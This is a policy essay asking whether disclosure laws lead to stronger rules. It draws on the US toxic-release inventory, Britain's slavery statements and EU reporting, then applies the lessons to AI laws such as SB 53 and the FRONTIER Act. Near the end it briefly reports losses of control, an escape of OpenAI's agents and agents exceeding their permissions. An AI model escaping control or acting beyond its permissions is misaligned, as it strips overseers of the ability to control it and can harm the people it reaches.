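Two members of Congress who had written the disclosure law then became some of its most effective users by breaking the national figure into local ones. Lautenberg and Florio's *Air Toxic Report* (1989) listed emissions around New York by county and city. Manufacturers there had released about 56 million pounds into the air in 1987, more than the total in each of 36 states. More than 6 million pounds came from a small area around Exit 13 of the New Jersey Turnpike, a place any commuter could picture.

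Campaigners at the Natural Resources Defense Council did similar work, picking out 11 cancer-causing chemicals and identifying nearly 4,500 factories that released them, according to *Our Lungs Labor in a Chemical Soup*, a July 1989 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. The article supported a strict bill by Leland and Henry Waxman.

Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990, about 20 months after the first totals. Under the old law, the EPA had regulated seven toxic air pollutants in 20 years. The new law listed 189 and gave the agency ten years to write standards for the industries that emitted them, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*. For a large industry, the standard for existing plants had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12 percent of them.

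### How much the inventory contributed

The best evidence that the inventory mattered is that it helped change a belief about who toxic emissions affected. *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (Garrett and Winner, 1992) explains that many observers had thought the emissions mainly affected factory workers, whom another agency already protected. The inventory publicized the extent of the emissions nationwide and increased public pressure to regulate them. Garrett and Winner, two lawyers at a corporate firm, cite the Senate committee's report on the bill for this. So the data probably informed some people as well as motivating them.

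But several members of Congress had wanted limits on these emissions before the inventory existed. In 1984, Florio and Waxman had proposed further controls on the chemical industry, which the industry defeated. The Los Angeles Times' *Concern for Safety* reported that in February 1985, two months after Bhopal, Florio proposed disclosure, limits on toxic air pollution and evacuation plans together. That June, a House subcommittee held hearings on a bill to control 85 air pollutants. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Toxic Release Control Act of 1985* presents the bill as a response to 15 years of inactivity by the EPA. Congress passed the disclosure part in 1986 and the limits in 1990. The limits may have come later simply because they were the harder part of the same programme to pass.

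The politics of clean air also changed for unrelated reasons. During his 1988 campaign, before the first totals appeared, Bush had promised to amend the law. When he signed the amendments, Reilly credited the president's leadership with ending a 13-year stalemate (EPA (1990)), though Reilly worked for Bush and had reason to flatter him. In the Senate, George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of clean air legislation, became majority leader in January 1989. He succeeded Robert Byrd, who had resisted acid rain controls that threatened West Virginia's coal mines.

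Bush's proposal for the 1990 law covered acid rain and urban smog as well as toxic emissions, according to *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, a summary prepared after the law passed. The inventory was not designed to measure acid rain or smog, yet Congress acted on both. The House passed its bill by 401 votes to 21 and the Senate by 89 to 11, so Congress would probably have passed a clean air law without the inventory.

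The inventory could more easily have affected the scope of the section on toxic pollutants. The number of pollutants rose from 85 in the 1985 bill to 189 in the 1990 law, and the EPA's summary of that section cites the 2.7 billion pounds reported in the inventory as evidence that the problem was widespread. But five more years of research and frustration with the EPA could also explain the longer list.

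The inventory's data on pounds released could show legislators that there was a large problem, but it did little to solve the legal problem that had held the EPA back. The old law required an "ample margin of safety", which some environmental groups read as a ban on any emission of a carcinogen. Such a ban would have closed many factories, and the agency had regulated almost nothing while the dispute went on. Congress got around the dispute by basing the first round of standards on the best existing technology, an approach that did not come from the data.

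The figures also didn't measure how dangerous the emissions were. "Release does not equal exposure," Reilly warned when he published them. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that 22.5 billion pounds of "toxic and cancer-causing chemicals" were released into air, land and water. About 9.2 billion of those pounds, or two-fifths, were sodium sulfate discharged into water, according to the EPA. The agency had already decided that this salt caused no significant harm and proposed to remove it from the list. Estimates of deaths were much less certain than estimates of the pounds released. The EPA's summary of the 1990 law gives two ranges for annual cancer deaths from air toxics within two paragraphs, 1,000 to 3,000 and 300 to 1,500.

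### Britain's slavery statements

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies that do business in Britain and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement of the steps they have taken to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has taken none. The law lists suggested topics, such as training and risk assessment, but companies do not have to cover them.

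Compliance was poor from the start. An independent review for the government in 2019, led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, cited an estimate that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all, and said others treated the statement as a formality. The government could ask a court to order a company to publish, but it never did in the Act's early years. It opened a central register only in 2021, and companies did not have to use it.

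Campaign groups read the statements closely and complained about them for years. In 2020 the government promised to make the topics mandatory, and in 2022 it announced a bill but never introduced it. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2024 that large companies be required to look for slavery in their supply chains and act on what they find. Parliament has added duties for a few public bodies, including the National Health Service and Great British Energy, a state-owned company.

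So the readers were organized but had little usable information. Nobody could combine the statements into totals or use them to show that one supermarket's supply chain contained more forced labour than another's. Most of the victims were also abroad or in hiding, and no member of Parliament could point to a town where the figures looked especially bad. The case doesn't show that section 54 prevented a stronger law, since Britain might have done just as little without it.

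### Europe's advance and retreat

The EU's 2014 directive required large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on their environmental, social and human rights policies. It let them choose among reporting frameworks, and the European Commission later found that investors could not easily compare the reports.

The EU responded by requiring more disclosure. A 2022 directive extended reporting from roughly 11,700 companies to about 50,000 and introduced common standards and outside checks. In 2024, the EU adopted a stronger rule, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which required very large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their supply chains, and to prevent or end it.

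The first decade of reports probably contributed only modestly to that step. France had adopted a similar duty in 2017, after the collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people, and Germany followed in 2021. Companies operating in both countries had some reason to want one European rule. To find out how many companies already checked their supply chains for these harms, the Commission relied on a survey, in which about a third of the businesses that responded said they did so comprehensively. Six years after the reporting directive, the Commission evidently couldn't get this information from the companies' own published reports.

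The EU began to cut back the reporting and due-diligence duties almost at once. The Commission proposed the cuts in February 2025, amid complaints that regulation was making European industry less competitive. Under the version adopted in early 2026, the reporting duty covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The due-diligence duty covers only those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and it will not apply until 2029. The EU also dropped the due-diligence law's requirement that companies adopt climate transition plans.

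In the summer of 2024, the EU seemed to be a clear case of disclosure leading to stronger regulation. By 2026, the EU had greatly weakened the stronger rule, and no company yet had to comply with it.

### Why a list of successes proves little

People who favour disclosure as a first step tend to cite the cases in which stronger rules followed. The Toxics Release Inventory is famous partly because the Clean Air Act Amendments and a large fall in reported pollution came after it. Disclosure laws that led to nothing leave little to write about. The five cases here have the same weakness, because three of them are successes chosen for what followed. The ratio of three to two therefore cannot be used to estimate how often disclosure laws lead to stronger rules.

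*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that lawmakers and scholars concluded too much from the inventory's apparent success. That success encouraged a wave of similar laws, but the article finds that environmental disclosure laws often fail to change companies' behaviour or even inform the public. The article is mainly about pollution rather than later legislation, and it also relies on selected cases. Still, it shows that studying disclosure laws in general, rather than just the successful ones, can reveal failures.

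The stronger rule accounts for part of the inventory's best-known success, a 46 percent fall in reported releases between 1988 and 1999 that many people credited to disclosure. Releases into the air fell by 61 percent, but Graham and Miller point out that the 1990 amendments gave companies a further reason to reduce these. Some of the early decline reflected changes in reporting rather than lower releases. At the ten plants with the largest decreases from 1987 to 1988, better estimates and a better understanding of the reporting rules accounted for over 66 percent of the reduction, according to EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990).

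The choice of time limit can also make a disclosure law look successful. Rate-setting came 37 years after the Massachusetts commission. Most large industries acquire some new regulation in that time, so almost any disclosure law would appear to have worked if the limit were that long.

A more complete list would still not be enough, because the political pressure that produces a disclosure law can also produce the stronger rule. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the public is alarmed about 20 of 100 industries. Legislatures pass disclosure laws for 60 percent of those 20 industries and 10 percent of the others. Within ten years they also pass stronger rules for half of the 20 and 5 percent of the others, whether or not there was a disclosure law. Disclosure has no effect in this example, yet stronger rules are more common in industries with disclosure laws because the public is alarmed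 about a larger share of them.

| | Industries | Expected number with a stronger rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | 12 alarming, 8 others | 6 + 0.4 = 6.4 | 32% |
| No disclosure law | 8 alarming, 72 others | 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 | 9.5% |

Industries with a disclosure law are more than three times as likely to get a stronger rule, even though the disclosure had no effect. Public alarm could have come from the Bhopal disaster for the chemical industry and from anger about redlining for banks.

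To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to compare similar places, perhaps American states, that differed mainly in whether they had required disclosure. More than 30 states had some kind of right-to-know law by the late 1980s, and some had their own programmes to regulate hundreds of air pollutants. Researchers have used differences between states to study the inventory's effect on polluters, as James Hamilton describes in *Regulation through Revelation* (2005). They could study legislatures in a similar way, by checking whether states that required disclosure earlier also regulated earlier, after allowing for how much their voters cared about pollution.

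Without such a study, the historical cases show that legislators used disclosed data to argue for a stronger rule in 1977 and 1990, but not that the rule would have failed without the data. Proxmire, Florio and Waxman were all committed beforehand, much like the sympathetic members who responded to Zelizer's briefings on veterans' bills.

### What made the data useful

The mortgage and chemical laws produced numbers that people could add up and compare. Every plant used the same form and the same unit, so a reporter could rank factories and a senator could add up the figures for a county. Graham and Miller note that the 1986 law required the standard form and electronic access. The quiet months of 1988 suggest that the numbers became politically useful only after the government had compiled them. Massachusetts did some of this work too, by collecting railroads' accounts and pressing the companies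 to keep their books in the same way.

A figure can motivate legislators without measuring harm accurately. Pounds of chemicals were a poor guide to danger, and two-fifths of the most quotable total of 1989 was harmless salt. Early mortgage figures could not distinguish discrimination from differences in credit. Both kinds of data still motivated legislators, which is a reason for caution for anyone who wants disclosure to inform lawmakers.

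The figures also concerned legislators' own constituents. Residents of Linden, New Jersey, could learn what nearby factories released into the air, and residents of a Chicago neighbourhood could see that a local bank had made almost no loans there. These people were at risk or had been refused loans, so the problems could be seen before anyone died. In Massachusetts, the victims of the Revere collision had been ordinary passengers, and any reader who took a train could imagine being among them.

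Organized groups were ready to use the data as soon as it came out. The National Wildlife Federation turned the EPA's computer summary into a report in a month. British campaigners were also organized, but the statements they had to work with were vague, which suggests that organization can't make up for poor disclosure.

Two further conditions receive less attention. First, legislators already had bills to address the problem before the data arrived. The House had held hearings on toxic air pollution in 1985, and the wildlife federation's report included its own proposals. Second, the government made some effort to enforce reporting. In 1990 the EPA estimated that up to a third of covered plants were still not reporting, about as bad as the rate for Britain's slavery statements, but by then it had carried out more than 1,330 inspections and proposed over $7 million in penalties.

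There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions mattered most, and people looking back at a success will always find something its parts have in common. The conditions are therefore better used as a checklist than as a formula for success.

### Which AI disclosures meet these conditions

SB 53's disclosures compare poorly with the chemical inventory, mostly because of the form in which companies report.

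| AI disclosure under SB 53 | Comparable numbers | Identifiable victims | Organized users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI frameworks | No, each company sets its own thresholds | No | Yes |
| System cards | Some test scores, but companies choose most of the tests | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No required measures | No | No, the summaries are confidential |
| Individual incident reports | No, a short description is enough | Often, since most categories require injury or other harm | Only officials, unless they forward the report |
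| Yearly incident summary, from 2027 | A count of incidents | No, the state removes identifying details | Legislators and anyone they share it with |

The only condition AI disclosures clearly meet is having organized users, such as the Midas Project and METR. But much like the British campaigners, these groups have mostly prose to criticize and few figures they can rank.

The closest AI equivalent to the 2.7 billion pounds is the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to California's Attorney General. Anyone can understand that number and ask Anthropic or Google for theirs. SB 53's yearly summary won't provide those figures because it is anonymized, whereas Lautenberg and Florio could break a national total down to a single turnpike exit.

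A legislature could fix part of this by requiring standard measures like those Charnock and colleagues suggested for internal use, along with a count of how often agents exceeded their permissions. It would have to define the count carefully, since companies that monitor more closely will find more incidents. Comparisons would be fairer if companies also reported how many hours of agent activity they had checked.

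The lack of identifiable victims is harder to fix. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, and it helped that the company announced the break-in itself. But a catastrophic risk from AI threatens people everywhere, so no district has more reason than another to complain, and members of Congress can't look up their district's share of the risk on a map. Cyberattacks may be an exception. If AI agents break into a hospital or a water company, the people it serves will know they were affected and will complain to their representatives, whether or not SB 53 counts the attack as an incident.

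## Whether a mild first law makes a stronger one less likely

A disclosure law can prepare the way for stronger rules, but it could also become a substitute for them. Legislators and voters may feel that the law has dealt with the problem. Companies may back it to prevent a stricter one. A federal disclosure law may also forbid states to go further.

The worry is that interest in stronger rules will fade as soon as the disclosure law passes, before anyone has read a report. It would not be a problem if interest faded later because the reports were reassuring.

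### When a small measure satisfies people

Environmental policy provides the most direct evidence. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments on voters, activists and government officials to test whether companies can head off strict government rules by adopting modest rules of their own. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The result for activists is the most surprising, since one might expect them to distrust an industry's promises.

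The closest AI equivalents are the safety frameworks that developers published before SB 53 and the commitments in the White House Accord. A disclosure law is evidence of the government's resolve more than of the companies' goodwill, so people may react to it differently. But it binds every large developer, and voluntary programmes reduced the demand for regulation most when every company took part.

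*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports contrary evidence from two studies of contested business practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. When companies announced that they had changed their practices, public support for a law requiring the change could rise, though the effect depended on people's politics. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Malhotra and colleagues asked about government rules much stricter than the companies' own, while the forestry and egg studies concerned laws requiring what companies had already begun to do. If both findings hold for AI, voluntary system cards would make it easier to pass a law requiring system cards and harder to pass a licensing law.

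Six experiments on climate and retirement policy come closer to a legislature's choice, because participants decided which government measures to adopt. One measure was a carbon tax. The other was a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. The government would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Participants could adopt both measures.

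| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or when asked about it first | Support when the nudge was also available, or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, tax described as in the first experiment | 72% | 63% |
| Same experiment, tax described as raising the cost of necessities | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people, tax described as raising the cost of necessities | 45% | 26% |
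| Same experiment, with a nudge about retirement savings instead | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 people, half of them asked about climate | 61% | 43% |
| 641 public policy graduates, half of them asked about climate | 76% | 59% |
| 757 people, in the two basic versions of the last experiment | 70% | 60% |

Some of the smaller falls could be due to chance, but they all go in the same direction. The retirement nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax, which suggests people were willing to adopt two measures and lost interest in the tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem. SB 53 and a licensing law would both address catastrophic risk, so they resemble the energy nudge and the tax.

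People with policy expertise showed the effect too. More than half of the policy graduates had held a job in which they influenced public policy, yet the graduates rated the nudge slightly more effective than the tax, which would cut emissions far more. When the researchers asked about pensions instead, a savings nudge also appeared to reduce the graduates' support for expanding social security, from 64 to 54 percent, though that fall was less certain.

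In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Telling people how little the nudge would reduce total emissions raised support for the tax from 60 to 72 percent. Explaining that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised it to 73 percent. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the nudge. This suggests that people can support a mild measure without mistaking it for a solution, which is encouraging for anyone who wants disclosure first and stronger rules later.

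The experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. Each participant made hypothetical decisions only minutes apart, whereas a legislature might pass a disclosure law in one year and debate audits three years later. By then, members could have seen alarming reports or a serious incident. A disclosure law may also produce evidence that changes legislators' minds about AI, whereas a default electricity plan produces no new evidence about climate change. The experiments make displacement plausible, but we can't estimate its size from them.

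Raimi (2022) offers four guidelines for encouraging people to reduce their own emissions without weakening their support for climate policy. Campaigners should ask for specific actions with a large effect, describe that effect accurately, choose actions related to the policies they want, and present each action as a step toward a higher goal. By the same reasoning, a disclosure bill's sponsor should say that the bill doesn't require any developer to make a model safer.

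Politicians have a reason not to say so, because they want credit for solving the problem. Newsom's office called California's law a "nation-leading AI safety framework" while announcing proposals to strengthen it. A voter who heard only the praise could reasonably conclude that the state had AI under control.

### Why companies support mild laws

Malhotra wrote in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that companies have a motive to do somewhat more than the law requires, because it can signal to citizens, activists and politicians that the companies are solving the problem themselves and that onerous regulation is unnecessary. His example was stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply and may discourage governments from imposing a tax.

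Egorov and Harstad (2017) studied this motive with a mathematical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*. In the model, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts when no government regulator is active, and to preempt public regulation when one is. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. The model is about voluntary action, though a company could have the same reason to lobby for a mild law.

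A company may find it worthwhile to support a disclosure law even if it expects this to make a strict law only slightly less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disclosure law would cost it $1 million and the strict law $50 million. Supporting the disclosure law would save the company money on average if it reduced the chance of the strict law by more than 1/50, or 2 percentage points. A change that small would hardly matter to a legislator deciding what to do first. So even if a company supports disclosure purely to avoid stricter rules, its support is weak evidence that disclosure will prevent them.

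Companies also have other motives. Anthropic argued that a disclosure law would stop competition from weakening practices it already followed, and a developer that expects stricter rules anyway may want to help design them. Legislators can learn more from how a company responds to the next bill. If it cites the disclosure law as a reason to reject audits, it is using the law to resist stronger regulation, whatever it intended at first.

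A mild law can displace a strict one only if the strict one could have passed. In California, SB 1047 had already failed when the Legislature passed SB 53, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law. The risk is greater when a strict bill has nearly enough votes and companies offer disclosure as a compromise. Its supporters then have to judge whether they could win without the compromise, and they may not know until after the vote.

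### Floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails when the two conflict, and Congress can specify in a statute which state laws that statute displaces.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids them to go further. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but under a ceiling developers there would also have 15 days.

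Which state laws a federal ceiling covers can matter more than any single deadline. Congress could preempt only state disclosure rules, which would remove duplicate paperwork and leave states free to require audits or security standards. Or it could preempt all state laws on the safety of frontier models while requiring only disclosure. States could not then enforce an audit or licensing law, even though the federal statute would require neither audits nor licensing.

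A federal ceiling on state rules can block stronger ones even if nobody has become complacent. State legislators might read an alarming system card, hold hearings and pass a security standard, but the standard would have no legal force, and they could only ask Congress to act.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten states each have a 5 percent chance of passing a stronger rule in any year. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one state does so within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If only Congress may act and it has the same 5 percent chance each year, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The real gap would be smaller because states influence one another and bills often fail in several states for the same reasons. Opponents of strict rules can use the same calculation to argue for a ceiling, since developers might follow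 one overcautious state's rule nationwide.

A ceiling also removes a reason for Congress to return to the subject. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), a study of how climate policies become stricter, points out that a patchwork of state rules can prompt a national response by hampering commerce. Companies that have to satisfy ten states may accept a fairly strict federal law to get uniform rules, but they have much less reason to accept one if a mild federal law has already made the rules uniform.

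Congress could also choose something between a floor and a ceiling. Under the federal Clean Air Act, California can request a waiver to set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones, and other states may then adopt California's. According to Pahle and colleagues, this process has repeatedly led to stricter federal standards. A similar waiver for AI would limit companies to two sets of rules while letting one state test a stronger approach. But California's waivers need federal approval, and if an AI waiver did too, a hostile administration could block it.

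### The case for starting small

Climate researchers have developed the fullest theory of how mild laws lead to strict ones. Pahle and colleagues call the process sequencing. An early policy weakens an obstacle to a stricter one, the government adopts the stricter one, and that may weaken the next obstacle. The obstacles include high costs, opposition from people who would bear them, inexperienced institutions and fear that other countries won't act.

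Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that climate policy is so hard to begin because it threatens powerful industries before it has created any strong interest group in its favour. The first measures should therefore focus on winning supporters for later ones, by building new interest groups or converting existing ones.

California and Germany followed this course with renewable energy. Their early policies helped wind and solar companies grow, and those companies then lobbied for stricter policies. In 2010, California's green businesses helped defeat a ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's system for regulating greenhouse gases. The state's target for renewable electricity rose from 20 percent to 33 percent, and then to 50 percent by 2030.

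Early policies also gave officials experience. Germany founded its environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, mainly to deal with nuclear safety. The ministry knew little about energy policy until 1991, when it took responsibility for a law supporting renewable power. It later used that experience to design the much more ambitious law of 2000. California's Air Resources Board had regulated air pollution for decades before it took on climate change, so it already had technical staff and a working relationship with legislators.

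The European Union's emissions trading system is the most useful comparison for disclosure, because poor information was one of the obstacles it faced at the start. The system limits total emissions from the industries it covers and requires companies to hold an allowance for each ton they emit. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) traces the system's development through documents and interviews with 19 experts, many of them German officials.

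At first, governments lacked data on individual companies' emissions and had little experience of keeping registries. The EU began emissions trading with a pilot phase in 2005, when each country set its own limit and gave away almost all the allowances. The limits were too generous and prices were low, but officials acquired data and learned to run the system. The low prices also helped reformers, because they showed that industry had exaggerated the costs and were evidence that the system was too weak.

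In 2009 the EU adopted a single emissions limit that would fall automatically every year from 2013. It later made the limit fall faster from 2021, and allowance prices rose to about €20 to €30 after the reforms of 2015 to 2018. By then, civil servants, researchers, campaigners and some power companies wanted the system to work, even when they disagreed about its details.

The comparison is imperfect because the trading system limited emissions from the start, so the EU could tighten an existing rule. A pure disclosure law has no security standard to tighten, so legislators can demand more detailed reports but must pass a new kind of rule to restrict what a developer does.

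An early policy can create opponents as well as supporters. The EU made national renewable energy targets binding in 2009, then dropped the binding national targets in its 2018 reform, although it raised the target for the EU as a whole. Generous subsidies had become very expensive in countries such as Spain and the Czech Republic, and governments there had turned against them.

Supporters of the early policy may also resist the next one. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argue that early measures can build interest groups and reduce costs, but warn that they can also create excess profits and make a poor policy hard to replace. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies opposed replacing their subsidies with stricter carbon pricing. Leipprand and colleagues found that advocates of renewables and advocates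 of emissions trading for years saw each other as rivals, which does not fully support the theory that subsidies build a coalition for carbon pricing.

In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading toward carbon pricing across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. This broad sample makes it less likely that researchers simply picked a few famous successes. But, as with the older disclosure laws, the same political pressure could have produced both the early and later policies.

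### What a disclosure law would have to build

Pahle and colleagues set a demanding test for claims that one policy led to another. Anyone making such a claim has to identify an obstacle to stricter policy, explain exactly how the early policy weakened it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. Applying the test to AI in advance means asking which obstacles to stronger rules a disclosure law could weaken.

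Disclosure should help most with a **lack of knowledge**, provided that an agency studies the reports. Germany created an authority with about 160 staff to run emissions trading, but it mainly performed administrative tasks and did little to shape later policy. California's Office of Emergency Services could have similarly little influence if it only collects and counts incident reports.

A disclosure law doesn't subsidize an industry, so it creates fewer beneficiaries who might support a stronger law than a solar subsidy does. It may create work for model evaluators and compliance specialists, who would gain from mandatory audits, but these groups are small compared with the AI companies. They could also become an obstacle later, for example if private auditors opposed a government agency that tested models itself.

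Record-keeping and common measurements would make later audits cheaper, because auditors wouldn't have to start by working out what a company had done. Lower audit costs would probably do little to persuade a company whose main concern is a delayed release.

A state disclosure law does almost nothing to ease the worry about losing ground to China, which several members of Congress raised in 2026.

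Under the sequencing theory, disclosure therefore has a good chance of leading to stronger rules if ignorance is the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is the industry's influence or competition with China, the law may produce excellent reports without changing the balance of votes. The mild law is more likely to displace a stronger one if people also overestimate what it does and no later event makes its limits clear.

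Strengthening a mild first law can also take a long time. About 15 years passed between the EU's first emissions trading directive and the higher carbon prices of 2018. That would be too slow for AI, since developers may release several generations of models while one agency gains experience.

### Writing the next step into the law

A disclosure law is most likely to be an end point if a federal provision permanently bars states from setting any stricter safety rules. Automatic tightening does the most to make the law a step toward stronger regulation, because a stronger duty then takes effect unless legislators vote to stop it. The other features fall between these two and are easiest to compare by asking what happens if a divided legislature does nothing.

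| Feature | Result if legislators do nothing | Who needs to win a vote to change that result |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Disclosure continues after the review | Supporters of stronger rules |
| Agency must recommend changes | Disclosure continues, with the recommendations on record | Supporters of stronger rules |
| Automatic tightening | A stronger duty begins | Opponents of the stronger duty |
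| Whole law expires | Disclosure ends | Anyone who wants to keep it |
| Federal floor | States remain free to go further | Supporters of stronger rules, in a state or in Congress |
| Permanent federal ceiling | States remain unable to go further | Supporters of stronger rules, in Congress |
| Federal ceiling that expires | States regain the power to go further | Anyone who wants to keep the ceiling |

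A review date brings AI back to legislators' attention even in a year when little else does. California's Air Resources Board, for example, has to update its climate plan every five years, though AI would need a shorter interval. A review can also weaken a law, because opponents can use it to push for looser requirements.

An agency's recommendations for changing the law are more useful to legislators than raw disclosures. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to advise on the law's definitions every year. A broader duty would require an agency to state whether the latest reports justify audits, a security standard, lighter reporting or no change. The agency would need the confidential filings and staff who understand them. Zelizer's experiments suggest that legislators would pay more attention if someone they trusted explained the recommendation in person.

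The law could also require a committee to hold a hearing on the recommendation within, say, 60 days. The legislature can't bind itself to agree with the agency, but a hearing can make it more visible when legislators ignore the recommendation.

Automatic tightening can depend on a date or on a measurement. The early version of SB 53 used a date, requiring independent audits from 2030. The EU's emissions trading system uses a measurement. Under a rule adopted in 2015, a reserve would withdraw 12 percent of the allowances in circulation if they exceeded 833 million. The EU later doubled that rate for several years. The rule works because officials can count allowances. AI disclosures don't yet contain a comparable number, so a legislature would first have to define one, such as confirmed losses of control per million hours of monitored agent activity.

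A fixed date is simpler, but it commits the state to a stronger rule before the evidence arrives, which defeats much of the purpose of starting with disclosure. It also gives companies years to campaign against the duty before it begins, as the EU's retreat on supply chains showed. Legislators could compromise by having audits start on a fixed date unless the agency finds that the disclosures have made them unnecessary. They would then have to trust the agency with a decision that companies would lobby hard to influence.

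An expiry date helps supporters of stronger rules only if developers would lose something when the law expires. Developers bound by a state disclosure law are freed from a burden when it expires, so they can wait. Supporters of stronger rules may have to spend their effort saving the old law. If a federal ceiling on state rules expires while the disclosure duties continue, developers face the return of separate state rules and have a reason to negotiate. Congress could therefore make the disclosure duties permanent and the ceiling temporary. Even then, companies would probably ask Congress to extend the ceiling shortly before it expired, and an extension would be easier to pass than a new safety law.

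## Whether AI disclosure laws have been followed by stronger rules

In the 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois passed a law requiring AI developers to undergo audits, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the federal government suspend a dangerous model. Both measures borrow from SB 53 and go beyond disclosure, but the federal bill's sponsors mostly gave reasons other than SB 53 for introducing it.

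### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) started out stronger than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after California had enacted SB 53 and New York legislators had agreed to amendments. These removed the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text close to SB 53. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls the two laws' transparency provisions substantially identical. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the amendments added the registration duty and an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules.

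California's disclosure law, SB 53, probably helped to weaken New York's stronger bill. Hochul might have insisted on changes anyway, but she had a ready-made text in SB 53 to replace the bill's.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which passed shortly before June 2026, is the clearest example of a stronger rule following California's SB 53. It combines transparency provisions like California's with a requirement that developers undergo independent audits. That requirement may not be very strict in practice. According to Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, the act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards, but it gives no agency explicit power to define either. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

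California's 2026 laws on certifying verifiers and registering auditors prepare for audits but do not require any developer to undergo one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the states as laboratories testing different approaches. The states still disagree on important definitions and on which companies to cover.

### Three federal texts

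In March 2026 three members of the House introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, decide what developers must reveal about their training data, training methods and collection of users' data. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called transparency "the first step toward detecting and addressing potential harms" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). SB 53 had little influence on the bill, which is mainly about bias and consumer trust. Another sponsor, Don Beyer, had already introduced a bill of the same name in 2023.

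Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's proposal is much closer to California's law. On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, published for comment but not formally introduced. On July 23 they introduced a revised version of its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

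In the table, italics mark provisions that closely follow SB 53, and bold marks provisions that go beyond disclosure. "None listed" means the sponsors' summary includes no such provision.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (March) | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | *Safety frameworks and transparency reports* | Training data, training methods and capabilities | *Safety frameworks and transparency reports*, with **federal quality standards** | *Safety frameworks and transparency reports*, with **federal minimum requirements** |
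| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None listed | To federal and state officials | 72 hours, or *24 hours if lives are in imminent danger* |
| Audits | None | None | None listed | **Outside audits, plus licensed verifiers** | **Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers** |
| Registration | None | Required | None listed | None listed | Required every year |
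| Power to block a model | None | None | None listed | None listed | **The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict it** |
| State laws displaced | n/a | n/a | None listed | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no expiry date |

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) repeats many of SB 53's details. Both use the same computing threshold for a frontier model and similar definitions of catastrophic risk. Under both, developers have 30 days to justify a material change to their framework and normally submit a summary of risks from internal use every three months. The bill also copies SB 53's weak channel to legislators, through which Congress would receive anonymized, aggregated information about incidents once a year, beginning by January 1, 2028.

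The bill would correct an important flaw in SB 53 by counting a theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if it injured nobody. The escape of OpenAI's agents would probably have qualified. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after they knew enough for a "reasonable belief" that it had occurred. If the security warning OpenAI received on June 27 met that test, a report would have been due on June 30, three weeks before the company publicly admitted responsibility.

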